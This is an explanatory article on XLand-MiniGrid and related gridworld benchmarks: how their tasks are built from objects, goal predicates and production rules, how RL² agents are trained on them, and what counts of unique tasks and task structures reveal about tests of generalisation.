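# Procedurally generated gridworld tasks built from tiles, goals and rules, and what they test about generalisation

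## Reinforcement learning, tasks and the question of generalisation

A gridworld is a small simulated world of square cells in which a computer program moves about, picks things up and tries to reach a goal. Researchers use gridworlds to study reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act from rewards instead of labelled examples. Most gridworlds come with a limited set of hand-designed tasks. In a few, a generator creates millions of small puzzles by randomly combining objects, colours, goals and rules from a fixed vocabulary. All the tasks that the vocabulary can express make up the task space. Researchers who build these task spaces want to know whether a program that has practised on many puzzles can solve one it has never seen.

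### A task on a grid

*XLand-MiniGrid* (Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) introduces its benchmark with a task of this sort. A grid holds a blue pyramid, a purple square, a green ball and a yellow ball. If the pyramid is placed next to the square, both vanish and a red ball appears. The task is to get the red ball next to the green one. But if the purple square ends up next to the yellow ball, the task becomes unsolvable for the rest of that attempt.

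The agent is the program that acts in this world. At every step it receives an observation, here an array of numbers giving the type and colour of each cell in a limited field of view. It responds with an action: move forward, turn left, turn right, pick up, put down, or toggle (for doors). It can carry one object at a time. It receives a numerical reward when the red ball lies beside the green one, and no reward before then. The agent's policy maps what it has observed to its next action. A neural network usually computes this mapping, and training adjusts the network's weights so that the agent collects more reward.

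The usual formal description is the Markov decision process. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write it as a tuple M = (S, A, R, T, p). S is the set of states the world can be in and A the set of actions. R gives the reward for each step, T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and p is the distribution of starting states. The best policy is the one with the highest expected return, commonly

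r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes early reward worth more than late reward.

Our agent sees only part of the state, a condition called partial observability. The green ball may be behind a wall, and two different arrangements of the grid can look identical from where the agent stands. Such agents need a memory, because a policy that reacts only to the current view cannot go back for a ball it passed twenty steps ago.

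A trial is one attempt at the task, from the starting position until the agent reaches the goal or runs out of steps. The default step limit in XLand-MiniGrid is three times the number of cells, or 507 steps on a 13 by 13 grid. Nikulin and colleagues chose this limit to stop an agent without memory from brute-forcing the task afresh in every trial. When the agent gets several trials at the same task, together they form an episode, and the agent keeps its memory from one trial to the next.

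### Memorised tasks and generated tasks

If the pyramid, the square and the balls started every trial in the same cells, a policy could earn the full reward by repeating a fixed sequence of moves, without using its observations. Its score would then drop sharply if the pyramid started even one cell away.

For a long time the standard benchmarks could not reveal this. As Kirk and colleagues point out, researchers using Atari games and MuJoCo, a physics simulator popular in robotics, tested a policy on the same environment it had trained in. In supervised learning, such as image recognition, researchers normally keep test examples out of the training set. When researchers changed the environment a little, or merely started it from a new random seed, many policies failed.

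In *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang (2018) used randomised rewards to test for memorisation and found that agents in simulated environments generalise well once the training data are diverse enough. That can take a great many training environments, however. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Cobbe and colleagues generated random mazes between 3 and 25 cells wide and showed the agent only the 9-by-9 patch around it. Even after training on 20,000 mazes, agents did markedly better on those mazes than on new ones.

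The generalisation gap is the average return on the training tasks minus the average return on the test tasks. A small gap does not by itself show that an agent generalises, because a policy that acts at random has a gap of about zero. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe et al., 2019), which presents the Procgen suite of arcade-style games, recommends training on 500 generated levels of each game and testing on others. Agents overfitted heavily in most of the games, and in some of the rest the gap was small only because they played badly on both sets of levels.

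Large training sets more or less require a generator, because drawing 20,000 mazes by hand is impractical. A generator also supplies test tasks that come from the same source as the training tasks but were not among them. Kirk and colleagues argue, however, that if researchers can choose only a random seed, a test on new seeds can rule out memorisation but little else, because they can't tell what was new about the test levels. They recommend environments in which the researcher controls particular factors and a program fills in the detail. Task spaces with an explicit vocabulary of goals and rules allow this kind of control.

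### What can be new about a new task

An agent that has trained on tasks like the one with the pyramid might meet any of the following at test time:

- A new layout. The walls, doors or starting positions differ, but pyramid and square still make a red ball, and the red ball still belongs next to the green one. In the formal description this is mainly a change in the starting state.
- A new goal. The agent must now hold the red ball, say, instead of placing it beside another. The reward function R changes.
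- New rules. The pyramid and the square now turn into a yellow key. The transition function T changes, and a habit that used to pay off leads nowhere.
- A new combination of known parts. The agent has met this goal before, and each of these rules, but never all of them in one task.

Kirk and colleagues call the last case combinatorial interpolation and explain it with a simulated physical world. During training, either friction or gravity varies between 0.5 and 1 while the other stays at 1. A test with both at 0.5 combines values that the agent has experienced separately but never together. A test with friction at 0.2 requires extrapolation, and Kirk and colleagues see no reason to expect an ordinary policy to respond correctly.

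When tasks are built from a fixed vocabulary and an agent trains on millions of them, a new random task is nearly always just a new combination of goal types, rule types and objects that appeared in training. To test an agent on an unfamiliar kind of goal or rule, researchers have to deliberately exclude that kind from training.

Layouts are by far the easiest thing to vary, so researchers vary them most often. Of the 55 environments in the survey, 42 vary the starting state, 20 the reward and 19 the dynamics, meaning how the world responds to actions.

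### First attempts and later attempts

Zero-shot generalisation is how well a policy performs on its first attempt at an unseen task, and few-shot adaptation is how much it improves over a few further attempts. The boundary is slightly blurred, because Kirk and colleagues count a policy as zero-shot even if it adapts to the task during its single attempt.

The distinction matters most when the agent does not know the rules. In their main experiments, Nikulin and colleagues hide both the goal and the rules. On the first trial of an unseen task, no agent could know that the pyramid belongs next to the square or that the yellow ball is a trap, so it can only try things. A poor first trial may therefore reflect missing information rather than poor generalisation, and whether the third or fourth trial goes better is more telling. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023),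 DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team likewise argues that for any agent of limited reasoning power there are tasks it cannot solve zero-shot but can make progress on if it learns quickly from feedback.

An agent can use what it remembers from earlier trials only if the reset leaves it unchanged. In XLand 2.0, a 3D task space, each trial starts from the same state except for the direction the agent faces, so remembering where things are is useful. XLand-MiniGrid places the objects at new random positions at each reset, so remembering where an object was no longer helps, though remembering what it does still helps a lot.

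### Meta-reinforcement learning

Ordinary reinforcement learning adapts to a new task slowly, by changing the network's weights. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, note that an agent of the time needed the equivalent of nearly 40 days of non-stop play to master one Atari game, compared with two hours for a human player. Meta-reinforcement learning does this slow learning in advance, training the agent on many tasks so that it learns how to work out a new one from experience without further changes to its weights.

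RL² is about the simplest way to do this. It uses a recurrent network, which carries a hidden state, a list of numbers that it updates at every step and that serves as its memory. Training repeats a short cycle:

1. Draw a task at random and let the agent attempt it n times.
2. At each step, feed the network the current observation together with its last action, the reward that followed and a signal for whether the trial has just ended.
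3. Keep the hidden state from one trial to the next, and wipe it only when a new task begins.
4. Adjust the weights with a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, so as to raise the total reward over all n trials.

Discounting aside, the network is trained to maximise the average over tasks of G₁ + G₂ + … + Gₙ, where Gᵢ is the reward from trial i. Because later trials count towards the sum, exploring in the first trial can raise the total even if it lowers G₁. Because the tasks differ, no single fixed routine earns much, so the network has to use its record of actions and rewards to infer which task it is in. Learning therefore happens at two speeds, with the weights changing slowly over the whole of training and the hidden state adapting within a few trials.

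One test in the RL² paper shows the intended behaviour well. The agent enters a random maze with a hidden target, and both stay the same for several trials. It loses 0.04 points per time step and gains 1 for reaching the target. The best strategy is to search efficiently in the first trial and walk straight to the target in the next.

Duan and colleagues also compared RL² with algorithms that people had designed for bandit problems, in which a player chooses among slot machines with unknown odds. With 5 machines and 10 pulls, RL² collected 6.7 points on average, which matched the best of these algorithms and beat the 5.0 of random play. With 50 machines and 500 pulls, it collected 438.9, against 463.7 for the Gittins index, a classical method from statistics. The same network matched the Gittins index when the researchers trained it to imitate that method's choices. The network could therefore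 represent the better strategy, but the slow outer learning had not produced it. When an agent adapts badly, its network may likewise be able to represent a better strategy that training did not produce.

The original paper uses the two terms the other way round, with "episode" meaning a single attempt and "trial" meaning the whole series. DeepMind reversed that convention, and most work on XLand follows DeepMind's usage.

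*Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) treats RL² as the first landmark among memory-based meta-learners and follows this line of work to DeepMind's Adaptive Agent (AdA). (Another family of methods instead changes the weights for each new task, starting from weights that need only a few small changes.) AdA keeps the RL² scheme but replaces the simple recurrent network with a large Transformer, the architecture behind modern language models. The baseline agent in XLand-MiniGrid is RL² in nearly its original form.

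### From MiniGrid to XLand-MiniGrid

These grids take their look from MiniGrid, a library that began at Mila, a research institute in Montreal. *Minigrid & Miniworld* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Dai and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a minimal toolkit for goal-oriented tasks. In one environment, the agent reads an instruction such as "go to the red ball". The instruction names one of six colours and one of three types of object, and it can change at each reset.

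*BabyAI* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues, 2018) introduces 19 levels built on MiniGrid and a small grammar that can produce 2.48 × 10¹⁹ different instructions, such as "put a ball next to the blue door". The Farama Foundation now maintains MiniGrid and BabyAI in one library. Although the goals vary, the rules of the world are the same in every task. For example, a key always opens a door of its own colour. An agent can therefore learn these rules once, in its weights, and doesn't have to discover them again in each new task.

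DeepMind's XLand, a 3D world with simulated physics, appeared in 2021. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) observed that well-known earlier game-playing agents had faced new maps and opponents at test time, but always the same goals. In XLand the goals also vary. A generator builds them from simple conditions, such as being near a purple sphere, and combines them with generated terrain and other players. XLand 2.0 (2023) added production rules, which replace objects with others when a condition holds. This meant that the rules of the world could also differ between tasks, and the agent might have to discover them by experiment.

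Few people outside DeepMind could build on this because XLand was not public and training AdA once took about five weeks on 64 of Google's TPUv3 chips. A smaller "teacher" network took one week and AdA itself took four, and AdA was still improving when the run ended. Nikulin and colleagues suspect that such large computing requirements explain why most academic work on adaptive agents had stayed with very simple problems, such as finding a spot in an empty room.

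XLand-MiniGrid, first released in 2023 and presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, puts goals and production rules in the style of XLand 2.0 on grids in the style of MiniGrid. It was written from scratch in JAX, a programming framework that lets thousands of copies of the grid run in parallel on a graphics processor, at millions of steps per second. One experiment ran for a trillion steps. AdA's teacher had taken about a week to train for 25 billion steps; at that rate, a trillion would take about forty weeks. XLand-MiniGrid is faster partly because its first release has no other players, no physics and only a handful of fixed room plans.

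## The parts of a task: objects, colours, goals and rules

In XLand-MiniGrid, a task is a ruleset. The library's Python Package Index (PyPI) page, *JAX-accelerated meta-reinforcement learning environments inspired by XLand and MiniGrid*, defines a ruleset as a goal, some rules and the objects present at the start. Each task has only one goal. The layout is separate, so the same ruleset can run in one open room or in a grid of nine rooms.

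Some rulesets involve very few objects. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), an audit of how much memory helps agents in this environment, uses one with only a red ball and a green key on a 7 by 7 grid. The agent succeeds by holding the ball. The key is a distractor, an object that does not help the agent reach the goal.

### Objects and colours

A tile is the content of one cell and has a type and a colour. The library defines 15 types, seven of which serve as objects in generated tasks: ball, square, pyramid, key, star, hex and goal. (The "goal" tile is a coloured marker for the finishing point in many MiniGrid tasks and is different from the goal of a ruleset.) The other eight types are floor, wall, three kinds of door (locked, closed and open) and codes for an empty cell, an unseen cell and the edge of the map.

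Objects come in ten colours: red, green, blue, purple, yellow, grey, white, brown, pink and orange. Seven types in ten colours make 70 different objects. The library also has black, but the generator does not use it for objects.

Goals and rules refer to an object only by its type and colour, so a rule that mentions a red ball applies to any red ball. Pyramids have no behaviour that carries over from task to task, so a blue pyramid may be essential in one ruleset and useless in the next.

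### Goal predicates

A goal predicate is a true-or-false condition on the state of the world. Nikulin and colleagues list 14, not counting a placeholder that is always false. In their list, a and b stand for any object, and x and y for grid coordinates.

| Group | Predicate | True when |
|---|---|---|
| Agent holds | AgentHold(a) | the agent is carrying a |
| Agent near | AgentNear(a) | the agent and a are on neighbouring cells |
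| Agent near, directional | AgentNearUp, -Right, -Down, -Left(a) | a is one cell above, right of, below or left of the agent |
| Tile near tile | TileNear(a, b) | a and b are on neighbouring cells |
| Tile near tile, directional | TileNearUp, -Right, -Down, -Left(a, b) | b is one cell above, right of, below or left of a |
| Position | AgentOnTile(a) | the agent is standing on a |
| Position | AgentOnPosition(x, y) | the agent is at (x, y) |
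| Position | TileOnPosition(a, x, y) | a is at (x, y) |

The agent has its own predicates because the software does not treat it as an object. Some predicates overlap, so two goals can be written differently and still reward the same arrangement. For example, TileNearUp(a, b) is true exactly when TileNearDown(b, a) is true.

A benchmark does not have to use every goal and rule type in the library. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026), which trains agents on goals that a second policy proposes, reports 13 goal types and 10 rule types in its benchmarks, one fewer of each than the library defines.

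### Production rules

Production rules use many of the same conditions, but they change the world when the condition holds. There are 11, again not counting a placeholder.

| Rule | Condition | Removed | Created |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHold(a) → c | the agent is carrying a | a | c |
| AgentNear(a) → c, plus four directional versions | a is next to the agent, or on the given side of it | a | c |
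| TileNear(a, b) → c, plus four directional versions | b is next to a, or on the given side of it | a and b | c, in place of one of them |

No rule has a position as its condition. Each rule creates at most one object, so the number of objects on the grid can never rise during a trial. Every reaction between two objects leaves one fewer, so combining four starting objects into one takes three such reactions. The generator makes things disappear by setting c to a piece of black floor, as the list has no special rule for this.

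The rules are deterministic, so the same arrangement always has the same result within a task, but one observation may not be enough to identify a rule. Suppose the agent places a pyramid to the left of a square and a red ball appears. The rule could be TileNear, which works on any side, or a directional rule that works only on that side. The agent could find out by trying another side, but it can also repeat the arrangement that worked without learning which rule applies.

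### What happens in a step

At each step the agent receives a view of a small part of the grid. In *Memory or a Clock?* this view covers the 5 by 5 cells in front of the agent. Each cell is described by two numbers, one for type and one for colour, so the observation is a list of 50 numbers. In the version that *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, the agent also receives its heading. The heading matters for directional rules because "above" is defined relative to the grid, while the view turns with the agent.

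The numbers are only labels. Blue is 5, purple is 6 and yellow is 7, but this does not mean that purple is halfway between blue and yellow. Nikulin and colleagues therefore advise against treating the observation as an image, although they say doing so usually works. They recommend embeddings, in which the network learns a separate list of numbers for each label. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* uses one embedding table for shapes and another for colours, each giving 16 numbers per label. *Memory or a Clock?* scales the labels to lie between 0 and 1. One drawback of embeddings is that an object type missing from training has no trained embedding.

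A setting determines whether walls block the agent's view. The agent chooses one of its six actions. Since it can carry only one object, it has to bring objects together one at a time.

After the action, the environment checks the rules and the goal, but only where the action could affect them. For example, it checks a TileNear rule only after the agent has put something down. This saves computation, but it also has a small effect on play. If a pyramid and a square start a trial side by side, they will not react at least until the agent puts an object down.

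When the goal predicate comes out true, the trial ends and the agent receives

1 − 0.9 × t/T

where t is the current step and T the maximum number of steps. Failure earns 0. A success on the very last step still earns 0.1, and a faster one earns more, so the score mixes how often the agent succeeds with how quickly. An average of 0.5 could come from an agent that solves every task a little after the halfway point, or from one that solves half of them almost at once and fails the rest.

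The score also depends on the step limit T, which researchers sometimes change. On a 13 by 13 grid with the default limit of 507 steps, success at step 100 earns about 0.82. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* cuts the limit to 256, which lowers the score for the same behaviour to about 0.65. It also starts every trial of an episode from the same state, whereas the default is to place the objects afresh. Results from two papers that use XLand-MiniGrid may therefore not be directly comparable.

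### The pyramid task, move by move

In this notation, the task with the blue pyramid has one goal, TileNear(red ball, green ball), and two rules. The first is TileNear(blue pyramid, purple square) → red ball. The second applies to the purple square and the yellow ball. (Nikulin and colleagues write "red circle", because the library draws balls as circles.) The shortest solution goes like this:

1. The agent looks around until the blue pyramid comes into view, walks up to it and picks it up. The ruleset contains no AgentHold rule, so the pyramid stays as it is.
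2. It carries the pyramid to an empty cell beside the purple square and puts it down. The environment now checks the TileNear rules and finds that the first one applies. It removes the pyramid and the square and puts a red ball in place of one of them.
3. The agent is carrying nothing, so it can pick up the red ball.
4. It puts the red ball down beside the green ball. The goal predicate is now true, the agent gets its reward and the trial ends.

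If the purple square ends up beside the yellow ball, the second rule uses up both. The grid had only one purple square, and no other rule can make a red ball, so the task becomes unsolvable. The trial continues, and the observation contains no signal that anything has gone wrong. An agent that makes this mistake at step 20 of 507 can spend the remaining 487 steps with no chance of reward. The next reset restores all the objects.

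An agent that knows the rules can easily avoid the trap. If it moves only the pyramid and the red ball, it cannot set the trap off unless the square and the yellow ball happen to start next to each other. Carrying the square to the pyramid also works but is riskier, because the agent may put the square down in the wrong place on the way.

### Tasks as rows of numbers

Inside the program, each goal and rule is a short row of numbers. The first number is an ID that says which type of goal or rule it is, and the rest are its arguments. TileNear has ID 4 in the list of goals and ID 3 in the list of rules. A ball has type 5, a square 6 and a pyramid 7; red is colour 3, green 4, blue 5 and purple 6. If each object is written as its type followed by its colour, the main parts of the pyramid task look like this:

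| Part | In words | As numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | red ball beside green ball | 4, 5, 3, 5, 4 |
| First rule | blue pyramid beside purple square → red ball | 3, 7, 5, 6, 6, 5, 3 |

Some rules need fewer numbers than others. AgentHold(a) → c has two objects instead of three, so the program pads its row with filler to match the length of the other rows. Placeholder rules can pad a whole ruleset in a similar way, so that a task with two rules takes up as much space as a task with nine.

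The uniform length makes it possible to run thousands of different tasks at once. A graphics processor is fast when it performs the same operations on many pieces of data of the same shape, so it could not process a large batch of tasks together if each were its own piece of code. In XLand-MiniGrid, a single program contains the code for all the goals and rules. It reads the ruleset as data and uses each ID to select the check to perform. In their main experiments, Nikulin and colleagues ran 16,384 grids side by side on one processor, and could give any grid a new task just by replacing the numbers in its ruleset.

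This design runs more slowly with more rules, because each one adds checks. Speed fell steadily as Nikulin and colleagues added copies of one rule, up to 24. Adding a new type of goal or rule is also awkward, because the existing types are written into the core of the program and users have to change its source code. Most users will therefore keep to the existing types, however many tasks they generate.

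Layouts are less flexible than rules for a related reason. The user has to choose a plan in advance, with 1, 2, 4, 6 or 9 rooms. If the program could switch between plans at each reset, it would have to generate all of them each time and throw away all but one. The positions and colours of the doors vary at random, except that the doors in the six-room plan stay in place.

Because the rules are explicit data, a researcher can also compute how to solve any task. *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* computes the exact sequence of subgoals for each ruleset and turns it into text for the agent to learn from. In most environments with hand-written code, someone would have to write such solutions for each task.

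### Goals in XLand

The original XLand has no production rules, but its goals can be much more complicated. Stooke and colleagues build them from simple predicates, each of which is true when one thing is, or is not, near, on, holding or seeing another. The things can be objects, players or coloured floors. In practice, there are about 200 such predicates.

A goal consists of one or more options joined by OR, and each option is a set of predicates joined by AND. One of their examples has two options:

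(φ₁ AND φ₂) OR (φ₂ AND φ₃ AND φ₄)

Here φ₁ means that the player is holding a purple sphere, φ₂ that it is near a yellow sphere, φ₃ that it can see an opponent and φ₄ that this opponent is not holding the yellow sphere. Each predicate has the value 1 if it is true in the current state s and 0 if it is false. The reward at that moment is

r(s) = maxᵢ minⱼ φᵢⱼ(s)

where φᵢⱼ is predicate j of option i. The minimum is 1 only if every predicate in the option is true, and the maximum is 1 if at least one option is satisfied. Say the player is holding the purple sphere but is far from the yellow one. Then φ₂ is 0, both options come to 0 and so does the reward. Once the player walks up to the yellow sphere, the first option comes to 1, and the reward is 1 whatever the opponent is doing. Any combination of AND, OR and NOT can be written in this form, which logicians call disjunctive normal form.

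The same notation can describe familiar games when several players have goals. In hide and seek, one player's goal is see(me, opponent) and the other's is not(see(opponent, me)).

XLand gives this reward at every time step, for 900 steps or about two minutes of play. A player therefore does best by reaching a rewarding state early and staying in it, which can be hard if a sphere rolls away or an opponent interferes. A trial in XLand-MiniGrid ends at the first success, so the agent only has to get the arrangement right once.

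Agents in XLand and XLand-MiniGrid also receive different information. An XLand player receives its own goal with every observation, but not its reward, so it has to judge from the goal and the scene whether it is succeeding. The RL² agent in XLand-MiniGrid receives its last reward, but in the main experiments it never receives the goal.

### Production rules in XLand 2.0

XLand 2.0 moved much of the complexity from the goals to the rules. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, a production rule consists of a condition and a list of spawns, the objects that appear when the condition holds. For example, the condition could be near(yellow sphere, black cube) and the spawns a purple cube and a black cube. When the sphere and the cube come within a metre of each other, both vanish and the two new cubes appear. The list can also be empty, in which case the objects in the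 condition disappear.

The goals became simpler, and each is now a single relation, such as hold, near, see or touching, or the negation of one. DeepMind's researchers dropped AND and OR because production rules can have a similar effect. To express an OR, two different rules can each produce a yellow pyramid, and the goal is to hold the pyramid. To express a sequence, the product of one rule can be an ingredient of the next. A sequence differs slightly from an AND in the original XLand, which required all the predicates to be true at the same moment.

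The agent always receives the goal, but the task can hide some or all of the rules. Take a rule that turns a yellow sphere near a black cube into a purple cube. There are three ways to hide information about it:

- Hide the whole rule. The agent knows that a rule exists, but not what triggers it or what it produces.
- Hide an object. The rule might then read "yellow sphere near hidden object 1 → purple cube". The black cube is missing from every other rule as well, and always under the same number, so the agent can tell that several rules involve the same unknown object.
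- Hide the relation. The agent knows that the yellow sphere and the black cube make a purple cube, but not whether they have to be near each other, touch or do something else.

These options let researchers vary how much an agent has to find out by experiment. When everything is visible, a task mainly tests whether the agent can follow instructions and navigate, but when everything is hidden, the agent also has to discover each rule by trying things out. XLand-MiniGrid can also show the goal and rules to the agent.

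### What the grid version leaves out

Nikulin and colleagues list four things that XLand has and XLand-MiniGrid lacks, the first of which is other players. In XLand-MiniGrid, every change to the grid during a trial results from something the agent did, so the agent never has to work out whether a ball vanished because of a rule or because another player took it. XLand-MiniGrid also cannot include hide and seek or tasks that take two players to solve.

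The grid version also can't combine several conditions in one goal, such as holding a key while a ball lies beside a square. As in XLand 2.0, a chain of rules can partly make up for this by requiring several things in a row. The grid version has no NOT and no relation for seeing, so a goal can't be to keep two objects apart or stay out of sight. But its directional predicates are more exact than anything in XLand 2.0, where "near" covers every direction.

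The third feature XLand-MiniGrid omits is rules with several products. In XLand 2.0, one reaction can produce two useful objects or return one of its ingredients, such as the black cube in the example above. In XLand-MiniGrid, a reaction between two objects always leaves one fewer object, which makes wasted ingredients harder to replace.

The last is varied terrain. XLand generates landscapes with ramps and several levels, where a player may see an object but have to move something else to reach it. It also simulates physics, so objects can roll and fall. XLand-MiniGrid has flat rooms with doors, and objects stay where the agent puts them. This makes getting around much easier, so more of the difficulty lies in the goal and the rules.

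## How random combination produces millions of tasks, and how different they are

XLand-MiniGrid's generator picks a goal first, then adds rules that make the objects the goal needs. If it picked the goal and rules purely at random, the tasks would be mostly nonsense. With 70 objects to choose from, a random rule would make the red ball in the pyramid task only about one time in 70, and the task would also have to supply the rule's ingredients.

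### Building a task from the goal down

Nikulin and colleagues represent each task as a task tree, with the goal at the root and the rules that make its objects below. The generator goes through these steps:

1. Pick a goal predicate at random, along with the one or two objects it refers to.
2. For each of these objects, pick a random rule that produces it, and pick new objects as the ingredients of that rule.
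3. Treat the ingredients in the same way, and continue until the tree has the chosen number of levels. This number is the depth.
4. Prune some branches along the way. With a fixed probability, an object gets no rule, and its branch ends there.
5. Put only the leaves on the grid, meaning the objects at the ends of the branches. The agent has to make everything else.
6. Add distractor rules and distractor objects.
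7. Throw the ruleset away if the collection already contains it.

The pyramid task has the form of a depth-1 task from this procedure. One rule makes the red ball from the blue pyramid and the purple square, while the green ball's branch ends immediately. The yellow ball is a distractor object, and its reaction with the purple square is a distractor rule.

In the main tree, an object appears at most once as an ingredient and at most once as a product, so ingredients have no spares and each product has only one recipe.

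Distractor rules create dead ends because they can take a useful object as input but always produce a useless one. According to *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, DeepMind included such rules in XLand 2.0 to discourage the agent from triggering every rule it comes across. Without dead ends, an agent could simply push objects together until something good happened, but when dead ends are possible, it does better if it remembers which combination ruined the last trial.

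Some distractor rules could make a task impossible from the start, unless the generator excludes them. Suppose the goal is to hold the blue pyramid, and a distractor rule turns the pyramid into a grey key as soon as the agent stands next to it. The agent has to stand next to the pyramid to pick it up, so it can never succeed. If a benchmark contained such tasks, even a perfect agent would fail them.

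XLand-MiniGrid mostly follows the XLand 2.0 procedure, but XLand 2.0 builds a chain of one to four rules that the player must trigger in order. XLand 2.0 then adds up to ten distractor objects and the dead-end rules, and randomly selects which parts of the rules to hide. To make a two-player task, it takes a single-player task and randomly replaces some mentions of the first player with mentions of the second. Both players share the goal but may see different parts of the rules.

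In a tree, both ingredients of a rule may need rules of their own, so each level can have twice as many rules as the one before, whereas a chain adds only one rule at a time.

### Four settings

Nikulin and colleagues published rulesets made with four settings, which they call trivial, small, medium and high.

| | Trivial | Small | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth (levels of rules below the goal) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
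| Probability of pruning | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Distractor rules, at most | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Distractor objects | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Rules in total, at most | 0 | 4 | 9 | 18 |

The last row follows from the others. A goal refers to at most two objects, so the first level has at most two rules. Each rule has at most two ingredients, so the second level has at most four rules and the third at most eight. A full tree of depth 3 has 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 rules, and four distractor rules bring the total to 18, which matches the maximum that Nikulin and colleagues state. In general, a full tree of depth d has 2^(d+1) − 2 rules.

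A full tree of depth 3 also has 16 leaves, all of which start on the grid. The agent needs 14 reactions to turn them into the two goal objects and must then bring those two together. On a 13 by 13 grid with the default limit of 507 steps, it has about 34 steps for each of the 15 operations. Since the reward falls with time, even an agent that plays perfectly earns less on a large tree than on a small one. At ten steps per operation, it would earn about 0.73 on the full tree and about 0.98 on a task with a single operation.

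The number of objects limits how deep the tree can get. Every goal or rule in a full tree adds two new objects, so the goal adds 2 and the four levels of rules below it add 4, 8, 16 and 32, for a total of 62. A fifth level of rules would need another 64, but there are only 70 objects in total. Nikulin and colleagues give the maximum depth as 5, which agrees with this count if the goal is the first level. They suggest pruning more aggressively to allow deeper trees, or adding distractor rules to make tasks harder without more depth.

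Most trees are much smaller than the maximum. The rough estimates here cover the 11 goal types that involve holding or being near something and the 11 rule types, and assume that the generator picks each type equally often and can prune at any object. In each group, six types involve one object and five involve two. On these assumptions, the average tree in the high setting has about five rules, and only about one in 1,100 has all 14. Pruning leaves about 6 per cent of trees in the high setting with no rules below the goal, compared with about 20 per cent in the small setting.

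The settings therefore overlap, and some "high" tasks are about as simple as "trivial" ones. Nikulin and colleagues caution on the library's page against treating the benchmarks as a progression from simple to complex, writing that "They are just different". For example, the trivial setting has the most distractor objects.

Producing a large collection takes more than five hours, much of it spent filtering out repeats. Nikulin and colleagues therefore ran the generator in advance and published the results as fixed benchmarks. There are a million rulesets for each setting, plus collections of three million for medium and high. The files are small because each ruleset is a few rows of numbers, about 193 bytes in the high setting.

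Fixed benchmarks let different research groups train on the same tasks. But according to the library's page, the benchmarks can change while its developers test and balance them, so two studies that name the same benchmark may not have used exactly the same rulesets.

### What "a million unique tasks" means

The published abstract by Nikulin and colleagues refers to millions of unique tasks. Two rulesets count as different if any of their numbers differ, so replacing a blue pyramid with a pink star makes a new ruleset. A large set of unique tasks can therefore consist mostly of the same few puzzles with different objects.

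An early example comes from the first release of the library, which had no general generator yet. One of its environments, PutNear, always posed the pyramid task with different objects. That release had 28 objects, and Nikulin and colleagues counted the possible versions like this:

C(28, 6) × C(6, 2) × 2 × C(4, 2) × 2 = 135,626,400

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. The first factor counts the ways to choose six objects, the next two count the ways to pick and order the pair in the goal, and the last two count the ways to assign objects to the rule and the trap. These combinations give the environment "at least 10⁸ distinct tasks". They all have the same solution except for the objects involved.

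The trivial setting shows the same effect. Take only tasks with the goal "hold object X". There are 70 choices for X. If the three distractors differ from X and from one another, there are C(69, 3) = 52,394 ways to choose them. That gives

70 × 52,394 = 3,667,580

different rulesets, more than three times as many as the whole trivial benchmark contains. In all of them the agent has to find one object among four and pick it up.

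This calculation assumes that two rulesets count as different even when only their starting objects differ. That must be true, because the trivial benchmark contains a million unique rulesets. Trivial tasks have no rules, so if starting objects didn't count, their rulesets could differ only in their goals. The 14 goal types together allow fewer than 70,000 different goals, even if position goals can name any cell of a 25 by 25 grid, the largest in the library.

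Ignoring the objects' names shows how much variety is left. Two rulesets have the same structure if consistently swapping objects turns one into the other. For example, "hold the red ball" and "hold the green key" share a structure, but "hold the red ball" and "stand next to the red ball" do not. It also makes sense to count mirror images, such as "a above b" and "b below a", as the same structure.

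Now let N(d) be the number of structurally different ways to obtain an object with at most d levels of rules. With no rules, the object has to be on the grid already, so N(0) = 1. Otherwise, writing N for N(d − 1),

N(d) = 1 + 6N + (5N² + N)/2

The 1 covers an object already on the grid because its branch was too short to need a rule. The 6N covers the six rule types with one ingredient. The last term covers the five types with two ingredients, with mirror images counted once. A goal works like a rule without a product, so a whole task has 6N(d) + (5N(d)² + N(d))/2 possible structures.

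An even coarser count ignores the conditions as well and looks only at the shape of the tree, meaning which objects the agent has to make and whether each needs one ingredient or two. Leaving out position goals and all distractors, the counts are:

| Setting | Structures | Tree shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 9 | 2 |
| Small | 315 | 9 |
| Medium | about 250,000 | 65 |
| High | about 160 billion | 2,277 |

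The trivial setting allows about 1.2 billion rulesets but only nine structures, so each structure appears more than 100,000 times on average in the million-task benchmark. The high setting has far more structures than any benchmark could include, so training on a million tasks covers only a tiny fraction of them. However, much of this variety comes from small differences in the conditions, such as whether a pyramid has to go above a square or to its left, and there are far fewer tree shapes than structures.

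Even in the high setting, object names vary far more than structures. A full tree of depth 3 contains 30 different objects, which can be assigned to one fixed structure in 70 × 69 × … × 41 ways, or about 1.5 × 10⁵².

Changing the names still matters for training, because an agent then has to experiment to find out what each object does and cannot learn this in its weights. But solving a renamed version of a practised puzzle shows only that the agent does not depend on particular objects, not that it can handle an unfamiliar structure.

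The number of structures does not measure how many skills the tasks require either. An agent that walks up to each object in turn and picks it up will solve both "hold X" and "stand next to X", although these are different structures. Two tasks with the same structure can also differ a lot in difficulty if one is set in an open room and the other in nine rooms with doors.

### Counting tasks in XLand

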